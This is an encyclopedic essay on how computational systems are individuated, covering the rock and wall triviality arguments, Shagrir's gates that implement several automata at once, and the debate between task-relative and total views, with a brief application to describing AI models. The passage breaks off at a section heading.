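# Task-relative and total individuation of computational systems

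## What it means to say what a system computes

In the philosophy of computation, to individuate a system is to say what makes it the computational system it is, and so when two systems count as computationally the same. This is difficult because one physical object can fit several mathematical descriptions of a computation at the same time. A chip that adds numbers may, with the same wires and voltages, also fit the description of a machine that does something else. Some philosophers hold that the chip's computational identity depends on which description is relevant to its current task, while others hold that it depends on the chip's whole structure, whatever the task. The dispute grew out of arguments about minds and brains, and it now bears on how people describe AI models.

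### States, automata and mappings

The mathematics of computation treats computation in the abstract, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* notes, but most talk of computing in science and daily life is about physical things such as laptops and brains. Anyone who says that a laptop runs an algorithm needs some account of how the physical laptop relates to the abstract algorithm.

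A physical state is a way an object can be at a moment, such as a wire being at 1.2 volts or a bolt being drawn back. An automaton is a mathematical object defined by its possible inputs, internal states and outputs, together with transition rules, without specifying what a machine is made of. A rule has the form (S, I) → (S′, O′), which means that in state S, on receiving input I, the machine moves to state S′ and produces output O′. For example, a turnstile fits a small automaton with the states "locked" and "unlocked". A coin unlocks it when it is locked, and a push then lets one person through and locks it again.

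Implementation is the relation between a computation and the physical system that carries it out. The philosopher David Chalmers set out the standard modern account in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2002), which had circulated since 1994. On this account, a physical system implements a computation when the system's causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. To map one onto the other, one sorts the system's physical states into groups and pairs each group with a formal state. One then checks that wherever the rules lead from one formal state to another, physical causes lead from the first state's group to the second's.

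A logic gate, a small component of digital circuits, shows how much freedom there is in choosing the mapping. *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, by Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, describes a gate with two input channels and one output channel. Each channel carries either a low voltage (0.2–0.7 volts) or a high one (1.0–1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | With high as 1 | With high as 0 |
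|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Some circuits output a high voltage only when both input voltages are high. If high voltage stands for 1 (true) and low for 0 (false), such a circuit is an AND-gate, which gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the labels are swapped, the same circuit with the same voltages is an OR-gate, which gives 1 when at least one input is 1. The electronic engineer Ralph Slutz had essentially the same example in about 1950.

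The freedom has limits. A NOT-gate, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, is still a NOT-gate after the swap, and Fresco and colleagues cite a theorem that any circuit made only of gates the swap leaves unchanged is also unchanged by it. The voltages are not open to choice either, because the list of which physical inputs produce which physical outputs is a scientific hypothesis about the gate that voltmeter readings can refute.

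Swapping labels renames the groups of voltages but leaves the groups intact. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, distinguishes this from cases where the voltages can be grouped differently, as in gates with three voltage levels. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, likewise argue that philosophers have usually put two distinct phenomena under one name.

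### Rocks and walls

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a much more serious problem than a gate with two readings. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he gave a proof that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, implements every finite-state automaton, meaning every abstract machine with a finite number of states.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through the construction in detail. The example uses a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton without inputs that alternates between two states, A and B. Over seven one-minute steps, the automaton has to go through ABABABA. The rock is never in exactly the same total physical condition twice, because it is exposed to changing radiation and gravity from its surroundings. So each minute has its own set of physical conditions, which we can label s₁ to s₇. We define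 a physical state *a* as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and *b* as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆", then map *a* to A and *b* to B. During those seven minutes the rock goes through *abababa*, which matches the sequence the automaton requires. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs, since one can always write down the required sequence and then assign the rock's successive conditions to it.

John Searle made a similar claim about the wall behind him in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He wrote that some pattern of molecular movement in the wall has the same form as the word-processing program Wordstar, and that a big enough wall would implement any program. Searle offered no proof, but Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), credits one to Jack Copeland, who later attacked the notion of implementation the proof relies on.

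Philosophers call these the triviality arguments because, if they succeed, saying that something implements a program tells us almost nothing. A rock would run both the slow and the fast algorithm for a problem, so it would be hard to explain why people work to find fast ones. Rocks, laptops and brains would all be computationally equivalent. And if running the right program is enough for having a mind, as many cognitive scientists and AI researchers had supposed, then rocks have minds. Putnam and Searle offered this absurd conclusion as a reason to give up computational theories of mind. Searle also concluded that computation is not an intrinsic feature of the world but something observers assign to it.

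### What would have happened otherwise

Most critics reply that Putnam's mapping is too easy to construct. An obvious objection is that *a* is a jumble of unrelated physical conditions, but Chalmers chose not to press it, because he saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could support it. His own objection concerns what would have happened in different circumstances.

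A transition rule from A to B means that if the system were in A, it would go to B, however it had got there. Putnam's rock matches one run of the automaton but doesn't satisfy this condition, even for the transitions it goes through. If someone had kicked it at 12:03, it might have passed into a condition that belongs to neither *a* nor *b*. The rock also doesn't implement rules that the run never uses. If the automaton has further states C and D, with a rule that leads from C to D, nothing in the rock corresponds to that rule, because the rock never enters a condition that corresponds to C. A vending machine that has never received a foreign coin still has a way of handling one, and an accurate description of the machine includes it.

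Chalmers then repaired Putnam's proof. He supposed that the system has a clock, a part that reliably steps through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays in whatever position someone sets it to. When the dial is at position 1, the clock's successive states can stand for the run that actually occurs. When it is at position 2, they can stand for a run that starts from a formal state the actual run missed, and further positions cover any formal states still left out. Every conditional of the form "if it were in this state, it would go to that one" is then true. So any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without inputs, and many ordinary objects have both, since even marks on a rock can serve as a dial.

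Chalmers argued that the problem lies in the automata. Without inputs, an automaton is little more than a sequence of states that ends in a loop, which is too simple a structure to constitute a mind or even a spreadsheet. With inputs, the sequence can branch, because the next state depends on both the current state and the input.

Adding inputs does not fully solve the problem. Putnam had argued that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with that input-output pattern. Chalmers found that this holds if the system also has a dial and a memory that records every input. For example, a device that always outputs zero would, once given a dial and such a memory, count under the definition as implementing an automaton that works out whether each input is prime and then outputs zero regardless. Chalmers called this result counterintuitive but admitted that he could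 not avoid it as long as automata have states without parts.

Chalmers addressed this problem by dividing each state into parts. In his combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of components, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], and the rules specify how each component changes in response to the others and to the input. Chalmers requires that each component correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and that the transitions hold for every combination of component values, including those that never occur. An automaton with 1,000 components and ten possible values for each has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and the physical system must move from every one of them to the correct next state. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary set of states would do so at less than one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰) raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

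The recorder trick is now impractical, because every component would have to store a record of all the other components at every step. With three components, the system triples in size at each step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers conceded that such a system is still logically possible and counts as an implementation by his definition, though he thought it should not. He suspected that the missing condition involves a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, and left it as a challenge. He also worried that requiring separate regions might be too strict, since computers with virtual memory move the same item of data from place to place.

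Some critics of this answer say that the old problem returns unless there are firmer limits on how physical states may be grouped. Chalmers has since entertained a requirement that the groups be natural, which is close to the complaint he had declined to press against Putnam. Shagrir, who disagrees with Chalmers about much else, judges that he has gone a long way towards blocking the strong conclusion that everything implements everything, and that anyone who still believes this of rocks and walls needs to give a new proof. That seems right. The weak claim that every object implements some automaton, if only one with a single state, still stands. But it doesn't make computation depend on the observer, just as the fact that everything has mass doesn't make mass depend on the observer.

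A more recent answer, the robust mapping account, addresses the grouping of states directly. Anderson and Piccinini summarise it in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*. Its central condition is physical-computational equivalence: as the system evolves, its physical states must carry exactly the same information about the computation as the formal states they map onto. Putnam's rock illustrates what this excludes. The rock's exact physical state at 12:04 occurs at no other time, so anyone with the mapping could work out the whole history of the run from that state, even though a formal state alone need not reveal it. The extra information came from the person who drew up the mapping. Anderson and Piccinini conclude that many objects implement no computation, a stricter verdict than Chalmers's, and that what a physical system computes is objective and determinate.

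### Which structures, and which of them count

Chalmers's tests do not settle what the two-voltage gate computes, because the gate passes them under both labellings. Its transitions are reliable, they hold for inputs it has never received, and no one had to group its states artificially. Chalmers expected this, since a system that implements a complex computation also implements many simpler ones. He saw no canonical mapping from an object to "the" computation it performs. The computer on his desk, for example, was running a text editor and a clock program at once.

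Asking which formal structures a system implements is different from asking which of those structures make it the computational system it is. *Implementation, individuation, and triviality in computational theories* (2022), a conference abstract, attributes much of the confusion between these questions to worries about triviality, and argues that each can become trivial in its own way. Philosophers can agree on the first question and disagree on the second. Shagrir accepts Chalmers's account of implementation, perhaps with some modifications, but denies that it determines what a system computes, or even whether it computes, since stomachs and hurricanes also implement formal structures.

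Two uses of the gate illustrate the difference. In a metal press, each input goes high when the operator holds down a button, and the press closes on a high output. The press closes only when both hands are on the buttons, and an engineer would explain this safety feature by calling the gate an AND-gate. In a burglar alarm, each input goes low when a window opens, and the siren sounds on a low output. One open window is enough to set off the siren, and the natural explanation is that the gate computes OR. The two gates may be physically identical, and no further measurement of them will settle whether they are computationally the same.

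On the task-relative view, a system's computational identity in a given context comes from the implemented structure that its task uses. The gate in the press and the gate in the alarm are then computationally different, and either gate's identity could change if its task changed.

On the total view, a system's computational identity comes from its whole structure, or from every structure it implements, whatever it is doing. The two gates are therefore computationally the same, and moving one from the press to the alarm changes only its use.

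The names "task-relative" and "total" are labels of convenience. Shagrir, who defends a task-relative position, frames the opposing idea as the objection that computational individuation is "more basic" than any one of the implemented automata. Versions of the total view differ over whether a system's computational identity lies in one underlying structure or in the full collection of automata it implements. Shagrir counts Anderson and Piccinini among those who deny that labels such as "true" and "false" belong to a computational theory. On that view, AND and OR are two descriptions of one thing the gate does. Fresco and colleagues instead hold that it is indeterminate which function the gate computes, because neither labelling is privileged, and they do not see this as a problem that needs solving.

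The triviality arguments matter more to the total view than to the task-relative view. If every object implemented every automaton, a rock and a laptop would implement the same automata, and total individuation could not distinguish them. A defender of the total view therefore needs an answer like the ones Chalmers or Anderson and Piccinini give. A defender of the task-relative view needs one too, though for a less serious reason. Without it, systems would differ computationally only in their tasks, and not in what they implement.

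### The same question about AI models

In their short book *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, which shares its title with the earlier article, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) include artificial intelligence among the fields for which this indeterminacy may matter. Understanding why requires a few terms.

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from other units by numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed formula to the sum. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network produces the outputs its developers want. The weights then stay fixed in ordinary use. The number a unit produces is its activation, which changes with the input. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text, and the text a user gives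 it is the prompt. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model, often on a small set of examples. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

These terms correspond fairly well to the older ones. Chalmers lists neural networks among the formalisms that a physical system can implement. The prompt is the input, the activations are the internal states, which have many parts, and the weights help fix the transition rules. A new prompt therefore gives the same automaton a different input, whereas fine-tuning, strictly speaking, produces a different automaton.

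We can describe a model by how well it performs on the tasks people have tested, or by what its weights could support under prompts nobody has tried or after modest fine-tuning. These descriptions can differ. A language model that fails arithmetic problems when the prompt asks for only the answer may solve the same problems, with the same weights, when the prompt asks it to show its working. Someone who has seen only the first test would report its results correctly but underestimate what the weights can support.

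The match with the philosophers' dispute is loose, because an ability is not an automaton and a benchmark score is weak evidence of which structure inside the network produced it. Examining the network's internals raises a new form of Putnam's problem. With enough freedom in how one maps activations to the steps of an algorithm, a network can seem to implement almost any algorithm. Describing a network by what its weights could support has a related weakness, since enough further training can give it new abilities. Anyone who prefers that description has to say how much prompting and retraining one can do and still be studying the same system.

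## Constructed devices that implement several automata at once

The gate in the metal press and the burglar alarm has only two voltage levels, so its two descriptions differ only in which level gets the label 1. Descriptions of a gate with three levels can also differ in which voltages count as the same state. Shagrir uses such gates to design devices that implement two automata at the same time, in the same place and through the same physical properties, which he calls simultaneous implementation.

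### A gate with three voltage levels

Shagrir's gate P has two input channels and one output channel. Each channel carries a low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6 volts) or high (7–10 volts) voltage. The output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and medium otherwise.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Medium grouped with low | Medium grouped with high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
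| high | medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high | low | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| medium | high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium | medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| medium | low | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low | high | medium | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low | medium | medium | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The nine rows reduce to the four rows of an AND-gate if 1 stands for high and 0 for anything lower, and to those of an OR-gate if 0 stands for low and 1 for anything higher. The two interpretations of P differ only in where they put the threshold between 0 and 1.

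Not every grouping yields a two-valued gate. If we group low with high and leave medium by itself, the input pairs (high, high) and (high, low) count as the same, but the output is high for the first and medium for the second. These outputs fall in different groups, so the grouped inputs don't determine a grouped output.

This result is much weaker than Putnam's and Searle's claims about rocks and walls. Under each grouping of P's voltages, a given voltage always stands for the same digit, each group consists of adjacent voltages, and the rules hold for all nine input pairs, including any that the gate never receives. P therefore passes Chalmers's tests for implementation under both groupings. Shagrir claims only that some physical systems implement more than one automaton of similar complexity, and he expects many others to implement just one.

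### Regrouping and relabelling

Papayannopoulos and colleagues name the two choices involved. Functional indeterminacy, which other writers call abstract indeterminacy, concerns which physical states are grouped into one abstract state. Interpretative indeterminacy concerns what the abstract states stand for once the grouping is fixed. The two-voltage gate has only interpretative indeterminacy, while P has both, since one can choose a grouping and then still swap the labels.

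P is not the best example of functional indeterminacy, though, because AND and OR are duals. Swapping 0 and 1 turns each into the other, so one could get both functions out of P without moving the threshold. A second gate, Q, avoids this problem. Its output is high when exactly one input is high, low when both inputs are low, and medium otherwise. Q is an XOR-gate, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, if medium is grouped with low, and an OR-gate if medium is grouped with high. Swapping labels turns XOR into the function that gives 1 when the inputs match, and OR into AND, so no swap turns XOR into OR. As Papayannopoulos and colleagues point out, that difference has to come from the grouping.

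A device can also have functional indeterminacy without interpretative indeterminacy. For example, a three-level device might allow several groupings of its levels, each giving a function that stays the same when the labels are swapped.

Interpretative indeterminacy also extends beyond logic gates. A device that adds turns inputs 1 and 2 into 3. If each number x on its channels stands for 2ˣ, the same run turns 2 and 4 into 8, and the device multiplies. Slide rules work this way because moving the scales adds two lengths, and the logarithmic markings make the result a product. Fresco and colleagues argue that one can also describe the cell body of a neuron that helps locusts detect approaching objects either as adding or as multiplying by adding logarithms.

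Functional indeterminacy turns into the triviality arguments about rocks if physical states can be grouped without any restriction. Dropping all restrictions on interpretation allows what philosophers call deviant encodings, under which a very simple machine seems to solve a very hard or even uncomputable problem. Chalmers's reply to Putnam therefore addresses only the triviality arguments, because conditions on how physical states change do not limit what the states may stand for.

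Fresco and colleagues are less sure that regrouping is a separate phenomenon. They call a system multiply specifiable if one can assign the same labels to its physical inputs and outputs in at least two logically non-equivalent ways. The two-voltage gate and a three-level gate much like P both meet this definition. Fresco and colleagues leave open whether the two cases differ in kind.

### An adder that is also a pair of OR-gates

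Shagrir places P and Q side by side and feeds both the same two inputs. When medium is grouped with low, P is an AND-gate and Q is an XOR-gate. Together they form a half adder, a standard circuit that adds two binary digits. XOR gives the last digit of the sum, and AND gives the digit carried to the next column. Shagrir takes this adder from the philosopher Ned Block. When medium is grouped with high, the same machine is a pair of OR-gates.

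Suppose one input is high and the other is low. P outputs medium because the inputs are neither both high nor both low, and Q outputs high because exactly one input is high. If we read the machine as an adder, the inputs are 1 and 0. P's medium voltage counts as 0 and Q's high voltage as 1, so the result is 01, the correct sum. If we read it as two OR-gates, the inputs are still 1 and 0, but P's medium voltage counts as 1, so both outputs are 1.

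| Inputs | Outputs of P and Q | As an adder | As two OR-gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, low | medium, high | 1 + 0 = 01 | 1, 0 → 1 and 1 |
| high, high | high, medium | 1 + 1 = 10 | 1, 1 → 1 and 1 |
| medium, medium | medium, medium | 0 + 0 = 00 | 1, 1 → 1 and 1 |
| low, low | low, low | 0 + 0 = 00 | 0, 0 → 0 and 0 |

Neither description determines the other. An adder that has received 0 and 0 might have two medium inputs or two low ones, and the OR-gates are in different states in those two cases. OR-gates that have received 1 and 1 might have two high inputs or two medium ones, for which the adder gives different sums.

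The two automata are not fully independent, however. Only a high voltage counts as 1 for the adder, and a high voltage also counts as 1 for the OR-gates, so no voltage can be 1 for the adder and 0 for the OR-gates. A user therefore cannot freely choose two calculations to run at once. Adding voltage levels would not help as long as each description uses a single threshold, because any voltage above the higher threshold is also above the lower one.

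A third gate, R, implements the same function twice. It outputs the lower of its two input levels, so it is an AND-gate whether medium is grouped with low or with high. When both inputs are medium, the output is medium. In that single run, the AND-gate under the first grouping goes from 0 and 0 to 0, while the one under the second goes from 1 and 1 to 1. Saying that R computes AND therefore does not fully specify what R is computing in that run.

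Shagrir concludes from these gates that for any automaton, however large, one could design a physical system that implements both it and another automaton "of the same degree", by which he means roughly the same number of gates and the same amount of memory. This includes automata with memory, because one can group the voltages in a memory cell in the same way as those in a channel. He thinks engineers could probably build such systems, though they would be costly and inefficient.

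Shagrir's machine implements two different automata with equal numbers of gates, but counting gates can make the second look richer than it is. The first is a half adder, which computes two different functions. The second has two OR-gates that share their inputs, so their outputs always agree and one gate is redundant.

### The maximal automaton

One can also describe P without grouping its levels. If A stands for high, B for medium and C for low, P implements a three-valued automaton with rules such as A, A → A and A, C → B. Shagrir calls an automaton maximal for a system if the system implements no more complex automaton that implies it. The three-valued automaton is maximal for P, as long as P does not respond to finer differences in voltage.

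Any system that implements the maximal automaton also implements certain simpler ones. One mapping takes P's voltages to A, B and C, and the physical transitions follow the three-valued rules. A second mapping takes A to 1 and both B and C to 0, which turns every three-valued rule into one of the rules of AND. Together, the two mappings take voltages directly to the digits of an AND-gate, so no further facts about the device are needed. An ordinary two-level AND-gate, however, doesn't implement P's three-valued automaton, because it has no third level of response.

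There are five ways to group P's three values. Keeping all three apart gives the maximal automaton, and the two thresholds give AND and OR. Grouping high with low gives no automaton, as we saw. Grouping all three together gives a trivial automaton with a single value, which every object implements.

We can also recover the three-valued automaton from the two simple ones if we keep track of which voltages each one groups together. Low is 0 for both AND and OR, medium is 0 for AND and 1 for OR, and high is 1 for both, so the pair of digits identifies the level. For P at least, specifying the maximal automaton therefore gives the same information as specifying all the automata P implements.

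Which automaton is maximal depends on how finely a device responds. Papayannopoulos and colleagues describe a device whose output voltage is the product of its two input voltages. If all voltages above 0.5 count as one state and all those below as another, the device is an AND-gate when the upper state stands for 1. If each voltage counts as a separate number, the device is a multiplier. A device that multiplied every possible voltage would have no maximal automaton with a finite table, because any finite table would merge some voltages that the device treats differently.

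### How common the phenomenon is

Fresco and colleagues prove that one kind of indeterminacy, called interpretative indeterminacy, becomes more common as systems get larger. They consider Boolean functions, which take some number of 0s and 1s as input and give a 0 or 1 as output. Only self-dual functions, which stay the same when 0 and 1 are swapped throughout, are free of interpretative indeterminacy.

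The proof depends on counting. A function with n inputs has a table of 2ⁿ rows, and the output in each row can be 0 or 1. For a self-dual function, reversing every input must reverse the output, so the output in each row fixes the output in the opposite row, and only half the outputs can be chosen freely. The fraction of functions that are self-dual therefore shrinks rapidly as n grows. With five inputs, it is one in 65,536.

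A second theorem concerns circuits. One circuit can compute two dual functions, so counting the functions would count some circuits twice. Fresco and colleagues correct for this by using collections that contain exactly one circuit for each self-dual function and one for each pair of dual functions.

| Inputs | Boolean functions | Self-dual functions | Share of functions with a different dual | Share of circuits with two readings |
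|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 75% | 60% |
| 3 | 256 | 16 | 93.8% | 88.2% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 256 | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | 65,536 | 99.998% | 99.997% |

These percentages give all functions equal weight, but the functions found in engineered and evolved systems are not a random sample. Swapping the labels changes a half adder, because AND becomes OR, but it does not change a full adder, which also takes in a carried digit from the previous column. A full adder's sum is 1 when an odd number of its three inputs are 1, its carry is 1 when at least two are, and both functions are self-dual. A circuit that adds long numbers with a chain of full adders is therefore still an adder after the swap, even though it has far more than five inputs. Fresco and colleagues say that they have not shown indeterminacy to be common in every class of circuits, but they present the theorems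 as shifting the burden of proof onto anyone who thinks that it becomes rarer with size in the systems that cognitive scientists study.

Both theorems also cover only swapped labels, not regrouping. How often real devices or neurons allow a second grouping, as P and Q do, depends on their physics, so counting Boolean functions cannot settle it. Shagrir cites Fresco and colleagues against the worry that a large device might compute equivalent functions under two different readings, and reports that this is very unlikely with five or more dual gates. The published theorems, however, count inputs rather than gates.

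### Whether structure can tell 0 from 1

In *Computational Individuation*, Doherty uses label-swapping to try to refute pure structuralism, the view that a system's causal structure alone determines what it computes. Structuralists have mostly accepted that structure does not determine whether a gate is AND or OR. Doherty argues that they must also accept that it does not determine which voltage is 0 and which is 1, because if it did, it would also determine which function the gate computes.

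The proof takes a system with NOT, AND and OR, and the operation f that replaces each digit with the other, so that f(x) = ¬x. This operation swaps the digits without merging them. It leaves NOT as it was, because f(¬x) = ¬f(x). By De Morgan's laws, it also turns AND into OR and OR into AND:

¬(x ∧ y) = ¬x ∨ ¬y

¬(x ∨ y) = ¬x ∧ ¬y

Doherty concludes that f is an automorphism, a rearrangement that leaves the structure unchanged. The digits 0 and 1 would then have the same structural role. If a digit is nothing more than its structural role, 0 and 1 would be the same digit, and binary computation with only one digit is absurd.

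The step that uses De Morgan's laws is weaker than it looks. A strict automorphism must map AND to itself, but f maps it to OR, so the structure as a whole is preserved only if the AND-gates and OR-gates can also be exchanged. They cannot be exchanged in a lone AND-gate, where the two voltages have different roles, since the output is high only when both inputs are high but low when either input is low. Doherty grants that some systems, called rigid, have no such symmetry, but replies that a single non-rigid system is enough to refute the structuralist. A circuit made only of NOT-gates would be a simpler and better example for the argument, because swapping the digits leaves it unchanged without any exchange of gates.

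The absurd conclusion doesn't follow even there, because a NOT-gate's output always differs from its input. Its structure therefore requires two digits, although nothing in it distinguishes one from the other. Doherty compares the case with complex numbers, where exchanging *i* and −*i* leaves the arithmetic unchanged. Some philosophers have used that example to argue against structuralism about mathematics, but mathematicians still count two square roots of −1. A structuralist about computation can likewise say that structure fixes how many digits there are without fixing which one is called "1". Doherty's proof thus supports a more modest claim than intended, namely that some structures give no basis for labelling their states one way rather than the other.

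### Unlimited decoding maps

Outside philosophy, Wolpert and Korbel (2025) argue in *What does it mean for a system to compute?* that many systems perform infinitely many different computations, depending on which decoding map one chooses. A decoding map is a function from physical states to the logical states of an abstract machine. Engineers decide in advance which physical states of a laptop stand for which logical values, but nobody did this for brains, cells or insect colonies, so a scientist has to choose the map.

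Their proof sketch uses universal Turing machines, abstract machines that can run any program. Such a machine takes a program p and an input x and, if p halts on x, produces the output p(x). Suppose a physical system behaves like this, so that whenever it starts in a state that stands for p and x, it later reaches a state that stands for p(x). If we consider only the starting states that contain one particular program, such as one that doubles numbers, and let each of those states stand for its x alone, then the system is a doubling machine under this map. Since there are infinitely many programs, there are infinitely many such maps.

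This is less surprising than it sounds, because the proof shows that a general-purpose computer can act as any number of special-purpose ones, which was already known. The doubling machine and a squaring machine, for example, normally use different starting states, because each needs its own program in place. In Shagrir's machine, by contrast, a single run is both an addition and a pair of OR operations. The sketch also compares only starting states with results and ignores the steps between them. Wolpert and Korbel say that, with more work, the result extends to a stricter definition, close to Chalmers's, that covers those steps too.

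Wolpert and Korbel add the restriction, often assumed but not stated, that the encoding and decoding maps must not do the computing themselves. Otherwise, whoever encodes the input could work out the answer and put the system into a state that already stands for it, leaving the system nothing to do. They suggest limiting how much computation the encoding and decoding may take, for example to an amount that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. This limit excludes many deviant encodings, but not Shagrir's two descriptions, since comparing a voltage with a threshold takes almost no work. It also doesn't reduce the programs of a universal machine to one, because adding a fixed program to an input is easy too.

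### What measurement leaves open

Wolpert and Korbel consider it ill-posed to ask which single computation a system performs. Their framework instead identifies the set of all machines that the system emulates. An engineer can work out this set for a small device. Measuring P and Q under all nine pairs of inputs is enough to derive the adder, the pair of OR-gates and the three-valued automaton, and to prove that grouping high with low yields no automaton. Someone who denies that one of these automata is present is therefore mistaken about either the voltages or the mathematics.

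People can disagree about whether the machine is really an adder without making such a mistake, because the same measurements support both descriptions. Assigning the machine a single computational identity requires a reason to prefer one of the automata it implements over the rest, and the measurements do not show that anyone has to choose.

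## Arguments over whether one implemented structure or all of them count

Defenders of a total view accept all the measurements of Shagrir's machine and conclude that nobody has to choose between the adder and the pair of OR-gates, because each description captures only part of a richer structure. Dimitri Coelho Mollo, whom Shagrir quotes, wrote in 2018, "Computational individuation is more basic, and non-semantic," where "non-semantic" means that it doesn't depend on what the machine's states stand for. Shagrir replies that people who build and study computing systems often classify them by the single automaton that performs the system's task and ignore the rest.

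### Four candidates for the whole structure

One candidate for the one structure that counts is the maximal automaton, from which the simpler automata follow. In P's case, this is the three-valued automaton. Shagrir (2018), in *In defense of the semantic view of computation*, credits Chalmers and Matthias Scheutz with introducing maximal automata into discussions of simultaneous implementation.

Another candidate is the full set of automata that a system implements, a suggestion Shagrir finds in Marcin Miłkowski's 2013 work. For a gate with a fixed number of levels, this gives the same results as the maximal automaton. The two proposals can differ for a device that responds to every difference in voltage, because it implements a set of automata but has no maximal automaton with a finite table.

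In *Individuation Without Representation*, Dewhurst (2016) proposes individuating computational systems by their physical mechanism instead. The proposal builds on Piccinini's mechanistic account, which defines a computing mechanism as a physical system that systematically transforms strings of digits. A "digit" is a discrete physical unit, such as a voltage within a certain range, and need not stand for a number. A processor is a component that takes in digits and produces others. Shagrir's machine has three types of digit and two types of processor, and Dewhurst holds that the table of its voltages contains everything needed to identify it.

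Gate X outputs 5 volts only when both inputs are at 5 volts, and gate Y outputs 5 volts when at least one input is. Otherwise, each outputs 0 volts. Either gate can serve as an AND-gate, X if 5 volts stands for 1 and Y if 0 volts does. But when one input is at 0 volts and the other at 5, X outputs 0 volts and Y outputs 5, so we can tell the gates apart without deciding which of them is AND.

Dewhurst also wants to avoid circularity in the work of philosophers who hope to explain what mental states represent partly by how the brain computes. Their explanation would be circular if what the states represent already helped determine what the brain computes. Purely physical individuation removes this problem, but Dewhurst acknowledges the drawback that whether a gate computes AND is no longer a question about its computational identity, which most people would find surprising.

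Coelho Mollo's candidate is the functional profile. He shares Dewhurst's mechanistic approach but thinks specific voltages are too fine a detail. If they were part of a gate's computational identity, a hydraulic gate could never be computationally equivalent to an electrical one. That would conflict with multiple realisability, the principle that different materials can carry out the same computation. A functional profile therefore replaces the voltages with equivalence classes, groups of physical values that the device responds to in the same way. P's profile has three classes, and a hydraulic gate with the same pattern of responses has the same profile.

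P's functional profile and its maximal automaton have the same table, but the two proposals differ over what else counts as computational. A defender of the maximal automaton can say that AND and OR are also computational properties of P, though less basic ones. Coelho Mollo places logical functions outside computational individuation, because identifying them may require facts about meaning or about the gate's wider role. The functional profile also fails to distinguish X from Y when each gate is considered on its own, since renaming the two classes turns one gate's table into the other's.

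The candidates lead to these verdicts:

| Systems compared | Maximal automaton, full set or functional profile | Physical mechanism, taken strictly | Task-relative view |
|---|---|---|---|
| An electrical and a hydraulic AND-gate, both used for AND | same | different | same |
| Two electrical AND-gates with slightly different voltage ranges, both used for AND | same | different | same |
| A three-level and a two-level adder, both used to add | different | different | same |
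| One three-level machine, used first to add and later as two OR-gates | same | same | different |

Shagrir's argument relies on comparing the three-level machine with a simpler adder and with itself when its use changes. All four total views conflict with the task-relative view on both comparisons.

### Shagrir's master argument

What Shagrir calls the master argument begins with three steps:

1. A physical system might implement several automata at the same time.
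2. A computational classification of the system might take one of these automata into account in one context and a different one in another.
3. Something must therefore determine which automaton counts in a given context.

In a fourth step, he argues that what the system's states represent does at least part of this work.

Defenders of total views accept that one system can implement several automata, as gates such as P do. They reject the claim that in some contexts a classification leaves one of those automata out. Shagrir needs only some such contexts, and he allows that a classification may sometimes take more than one automaton into account. A strict total view has to rule out every context in which one is left out.

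Shagrir's main example compares the three-level machine, M, with a machine M\*, such as an ordinary two-level half adder, that implements the adder but not the pair of OR-gates. Suppose you use M\* for addition and someone else uses M for addition too. Shagrir thinks we would surely want to count the two machines as computationally equivalent, without first checking whether M\* could also serve as two OR-gates. If the other person then gives M a task that depends on the OR-gates, the machines are still equivalent with respect to addition, but not with respect to their current tasks.

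A second example, adapted from a 1991 thought experiment by Martin Davies, concerns a sensor that performs a visual task by implementing an automaton S₁. The sensor also implements another automaton, S₂. Someone moves it to a new environment, where it performs an auditory task using S₂. Another sensor performs the same auditory task using S₂ but doesn't implement S₁. Shagrir thinks we would classify the two auditory sensors together, even though only one of them could have done the visual task.

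In Shagrir's most persuasive example, the task stays the same. A manufacturer makes a batch of sensors that all work by implementing S₁. Someone later discovers that the sensors differ slightly, since some also implement S₂ and others also implement S₃. Because they all still work by implementing S₁, Shagrir expects that we would ignore the discovery and still call them computationally equivalent.

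A defender of a total view can accommodate most of these plausible judgements by rewording them. M and M\* are alike in that both implement the adder, and someone who only wants to add can disregard everything else about them. But things can be alike in one respect without being of the same kind. To conclude that M and M\* have the same computational identity, Shagrir needs the further premise that being computationally equivalent just is being alike in the respect the task depends on.

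The batch of sensors gives this premise some support. Most customers would find it odd if a catalogue listed three kinds of sensor because of structure nobody uses. But they might change their minds if a fault pushed the voltages into the medium range and only some of the sensors kept working.

### Why something has to select the automaton

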